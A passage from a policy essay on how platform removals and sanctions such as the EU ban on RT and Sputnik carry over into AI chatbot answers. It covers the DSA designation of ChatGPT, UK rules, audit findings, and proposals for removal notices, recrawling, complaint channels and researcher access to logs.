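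It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the strict duties cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without a web search. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* cites Politico's reporting that the designation leaves most conversations uncovered. A request for the names of local election candidates should fall under the strict duties, but a discussion of whom to vote for may not. The Commission had not published the full decision when that article appeared in early September.

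The Commission had reason to avoid calling ChatGPT a platform, since the label could have implied that OpenAI merely hosts what its model writes and so deserves a host's protection from liability. But Christel Schaldemose, a Danish politician who helped negotiate the Act, objects that ChatGPT is much more than a search engine and that the strictest duties now fail to cover risks such as emotional dependency.

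OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could be one of these systems. The Commission can also investigate related systems, according to its announcement.

Their reading makes practical sense for inherited failures. The model decides whether to search, chooses among the results and writes the answer, so nobody could properly assess the search feature without examining the model. Under the narrow reading, the strict tier could cover a false sentence about the heater if ChatGPT found it on Reddit through search, but not if the model had learned the same sentence from Reddit in training.

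The European Commission had already designated Google Search, Bing, Wikipedia, YouTube and X, but other parts of the supply chain, such as small forums and personal websites, remain outside the top tier because they will never have 45 million users. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to be designated. Grok is partly covered through X, and the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems in January 2026. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

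Enforcement could also take years. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026. At that pace, a first fine over ChatGPT's search answers would come in the second half of 2028.

### AI search in the United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to search services of any size. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces it, told online companies in November 2024 that a generative AI tool counts as a search service if it can search more than one website or database. An assistant that searches the web therefore falls under the Act even if it is too small for the EU's top tier.

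The provider of a chatbot that searches several sites has to assess the risk that people will find illegal content through it, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, protect children from some kinds of legal content and accept complaints. Under Ofcom's guidance, the rules don't cover chatbots that don't search several sites, don't let users share content with one another and can't generate pornography. In February 2026 the UK government announced plans to apply the rules on illegal content to all chatbots.

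For adults, these duties mostly concern illegal content, so they would not usually cover false but legal advice about a heater. They may cover state-backed disinformation, because foreign interference is a priority offence under the Act.

### Russian outlets under EU sanctions

RT and Sputnik are a good test of controls downstream of the publisher. The EU has already decided that their content should not be available, which is the hardest thing to decide about most bad content. They also have no upstream moderator who might help, since RT will not take down its own articles.

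The EU banned the broadcasting of RT and Sputnik on March 2, 2022, and has since added other outlets, including eight in February 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *EU restrictive measures in response to situation in Ukraine*. The ban also covers companies that help to spread the content. Commission officials reasoned in a letter, *EU RT and Sputnik takedown order to search engines and social media*, that a search engine that lists RT helps the public reach it. Search companies therefore had to keep links to RT's and Sputnik's sites, and any of their content, including short text descriptions, out of results in the EU.

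Google showed that a search engine can remove a site from its results. SISTRIX's *EU Sanctions takes rt.com out of Google search results* found that RT's main site disappeared from Google's German results between March 12 and 13, 2022.

It is less clear whether chatbots have the same duty. The Commission's reasoning seems to fit them well, because a summary with quotations and a link gives people more of an RT article than a search result would. The Commission has also classified ChatGPT as a search engine, which supports the argument, though it did so under a different law. The Public's *EU court has banned the distribution of Russia Today* reports that the EU's Court of Justice has since ruled that the ban can apply regardless of the size of the audience, the amount of material or how long it stayed up.

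The duty probably covers answers based on a web search, but it is harder to apply to a claim the model learned from RT in training, because the answer may contain no link, quotation or other trace of a particular article.

Audits suggest that many chatbots do not meet such a duty. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. Its analysts asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages, producing 300 answers. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18 percent of the answers. The rate was 11 percent for neutral questions, 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

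ISD counted all sources it could attribute to the Russian state, including some not under sanctions, such as the foreign ministry. The share of answers that may have breached the ban is therefore lower than 18 percent.

Reporters Without Borders ran a more direct test in June and August 2026, asking six chatbots for news from sanctioned outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok gave full summaries with links and quotations. Gemini and Mistral's chatbot did so only after repeated requests, according to The Insider, and Meta AI alone refused. *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (Poukhli, 2026) adds that the first three sometimes produced their summaries even after finding pages that said the outlets were under sanctions, so the moderation signal had reached them.

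This test shows that a developer can make a chatbot refuse requests for RT, as Reporters Without Borders points out about Meta AI. The testers asked for RT, so the results don't measure how often people come across it by accident.

Copies on other sites are harder to control. In ISD's test, ChatGPT's answers in Italian, Spanish and German cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted, and Grok quoted X posts by RT journalists. Blocking rt.com would not have prevented either. To catch the reposted article, the search supplier would have to compare its text with RT's, much as systems do to find copies of news agency stories.

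People also click the links in chatbot answers. AI chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025, according to Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026). That is about 3,300 a day, not counting people who read a summary without opening the link.

Most sanctioned sites were also still directly accessible across Europe, according to another ISD investigation reported in UNITED24 Media's *Despite EU Sanctions, Kremlin Propaganda Remains Online Across Europe, Investigation Finds*. CEETV's *EU sanctions do not affect Russian propaganda* (2024) gives a likely reason. It reports a survey of 17 European media regulators, which found that the sanctions don't provide for anyone to supervise how the banned content spreads.

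Reporters Without Borders wants the Commission to investigate whether OpenAI is doing enough about disinformation in ChatGPT, and to start proceedings against the other companies. ISD has asked for guidance on how the sanctions apply to chatbots that cite banned outlets. The guidance should probably come first, since companies can't be sure what to do about reposts, or about an answer that quotes RT to correct it.

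### Passing removals down the chain

Outside sanctions law, an assistant usually has no official list to consult. Platforms could supply something similar by publishing a notice, in a form any search company could read, each time they remove, label or restore an item. A useful notice would include the item's address, the time, the action, the reason and a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the text that helps find copies on other sites.

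Without the reason for the removal, an assistant couldn't tell whether moderators had removed the heater post because it was dangerous or the author had deleted it when leaving the forum. Deletion by a departing author is no evidence that the post was false.

Parts of such a system exist. Reddit says its licensees already receive notices of posts that users delete. The Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to explain their moderation decisions to the people affected and to send those explanations to the Commission's public database. But the database is meant for studying moderation, and its entries don't include a post's web address, so an assistant couldn't use it to look up the heater post.

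A public list of removed posts could become a guide to harmful material. Listing fingerprints of the posts instead reduces this danger, since a fingerprint can confirm a match with text someone already has but can't reveal the text itself. However, fingerprints don't match rewritten copies. Small forums couldn't afford to build a notice system, but many run on shared software such as Discourse, and its developers could add one to the shared software.

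ISD proposes a simpler shared resource, a regularly updated list of state-attributed sources that AI companies would maintain together. This suits outlets that a government fully controls. It wouldn't help with Reddit, where a bad post may appear next to a good one. GDI's test also gives reason to doubt that blocking whole sites changes many answers.

Of these proposals, recrawling on removal probably offers the most benefit for the effort involved. The platform only tells the search company that a page has changed, and the search company fetches it again. A protocol called IndexNow already lets site owners send such messages to Bing and some other search engines. A law or licence requiring a new visit within an hour could have prevented nearly all of the 120 answers that came after the heater post was removed. A forged message would do little damage, because the search company checks the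 live page before it drops anything.

Recrawling a page doesn't correct an agent's saved notes or a copy on another forum. It also doesn't help if the crawler discards a warning label or if nobody corrects the page.

### Complaints to the assistant's provider

Baker's may see the false accusation in an assistant's answer before it finds the forum post. A complaint channel for the assistant would let the shop report the sentence directly, though the Munich and Aachen cases suggest that current channels could work better.

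When someone complains about an accusation in an assistant's answer, the provider would have to find the pages behind the answer, look for independent evidence, and test whether the claim comes back when people ask in other ways. Deleting a page isn't enough, because the next user may get the same accusation in different words from a different source. The provider could also forward the complaint to the forum where the accusation was posted, since the moderators may not know that the post is causing harm.

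The Digital Services Act requires hosts, including Reddit, to let anyone report illegal content. It doesn't clearly treat search engines as hosts, so designating ChatGPT as a search engine may leave it without the same duty. That would be odd, because the shop has at least as much reason to complain about ChatGPT's sentence as about the Reddit post.

People with something to hide will complain too, so the provider needs staff who can reject complaints and a way for a source's author to respond.

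### Logs and researcher access

To investigate a complaint, the provider needs to know what the assistant read, but the assistant's citations don't reliably show this. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, one of which produced no citations, so the researchers had to work out its sources from the wording of the answers. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 14,000 real conversations and describes a gap between the relevant pages that models read and the ones they cite. It also found that 34 percent of Gemini's answers and 24 percent of GPT-4o's came without any explicit web search. Those models are old, but GDI's finding about Claude is from October 2026.

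A provider could log every page that reached the model and keep the log for at least a limited time. Outsiders could then measure how long removed content persists in answers, and do so much better than the Fudan researchers could by deleting 27 articles of their own. For example, outsiders could take a sample of posts that Reddit's moderators removed and count how many ChatGPT answers used each post before and after its removal. This would require removal times from Reddit and retrieval times from OpenAI, since neither company has both.

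From January 2027 the Digital Services Act may make such a study possible. Approved researchers can request data from designated services to study systemic risks, and others have a right to the services' publicly accessible data. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

Access has been slow in practice. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six, according to PPC Land. Search logs also raise privacy concerns, but researchers studying removed posts would need only the pages and the times, not users' questions, so approval should be easier.

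Large customers can demand logs without waiting for a regulator. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, recommends that US government purchasing rules require transparency about what AI products cite. A government department or a hospital could write the same requirement into its own contract.

### When the removal was wrong

All of these measures also make a wrongful removal more damaging. Without them, a forum that deletes a patient's accurate account of a side effect removes it only from its own site. If every assistant followed the forum's removal notice, the account would also disappear from their answers, and they might exclude copies the patient had posted elsewhere.

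Having each company decide separately offers some protection against this. Suppose five search companies each wrongly drop 5 percent of good pages. If their mistakes were independent, only about one good page in three million would be missing from all five (0.05⁵). If they all followed one list with the same error rate, one in 20 would be. Real companies tend to make similar mistakes, so the protection is much weaker in practice, but a shared list would remove it entirely.

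Some removals are censorship. Chinese platforms delete much of what contradicts their government's account of Taiwan. An assistant that treated those deletions as evidence that the content was false would give answers closer to the official account, even to a user in Taipei. Applying each government's orders only in its territory would keep them from affecting users elsewhere, though people there would still get the censored answer.

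The sanctions on Russian outlets raise a milder version of this concern. The EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT's French channel in 2022, but enforcement has sometimes affected other material. TechNadu's *EU Sanctions Prompt Google to Deindex Over 200 Websites* reports that Google removed more than 200 sites from its index after Lithuania's regulator ordered blocks on sites that carried banned channels, and that some of the affected platforms also hosted legitimate content.

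Assistants can probably also protect readers from an outlet without blocking it. GDI accepts citing even a sanctioned site if the answer names the source and puts its claims in context. ISD recommends that chatbots either block Russian state-attributed sources or label them clearly. Labels would usually serve readers better than blocking, since a student writing about Russia's position, for example, needs to know what its foreign ministry said. For sanctioned outlets, though, a label may not satisfy the law. The Commission's letter made an exception for media organizations, according to Tonight's *EU sanctions demand Google block Russian state media from search results*, but a chatbot may not count as one.

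Whoever maintains a shared list gains power over what millions of people read. FDD wants AI companies to rank state-controlled media lower, and it names outlets from Qatar and Turkey as well as Russia and China. Someone would have to decide whether a public broadcaster is independent or state-controlled, and governments would lobby over the decision. The dispute over NewsGuard began with ratings that mostly affected advertising, and a list that every major assistant followed would attract much more pressure.

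Assistants can avoid much of this by treating most removals as evidence against a post instead of automatically excluding it. In the earlier example of a forum with 1,000 posts about heaters, the moderators labelled 60 false posts and 18 true ones. An assistant that dropped all 78 would lose the 18 true posts. One that gave them less weight could still use a true post when other evidence supported it. The platform would have to pass on the text with its label, which it can't do if it has deleted the post.

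Search companies should simply obey other removals, such as those of malware or someone's home address. Obeying a mistaken removal does little harm compared with ignoring a correct one. Even so, platforms should also send a notice when an appeal succeeds, and search companies should act on it as quickly as they do on a removal notice. Otherwise a post could return to its forum but stay missing from every assistant.

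Assistants should also tell users when a legal order has limited an answer. Otherwise, someone in Paris who asks what RT reported about a battle might assume that RT had published nothing, when the assistant had withheld the report.
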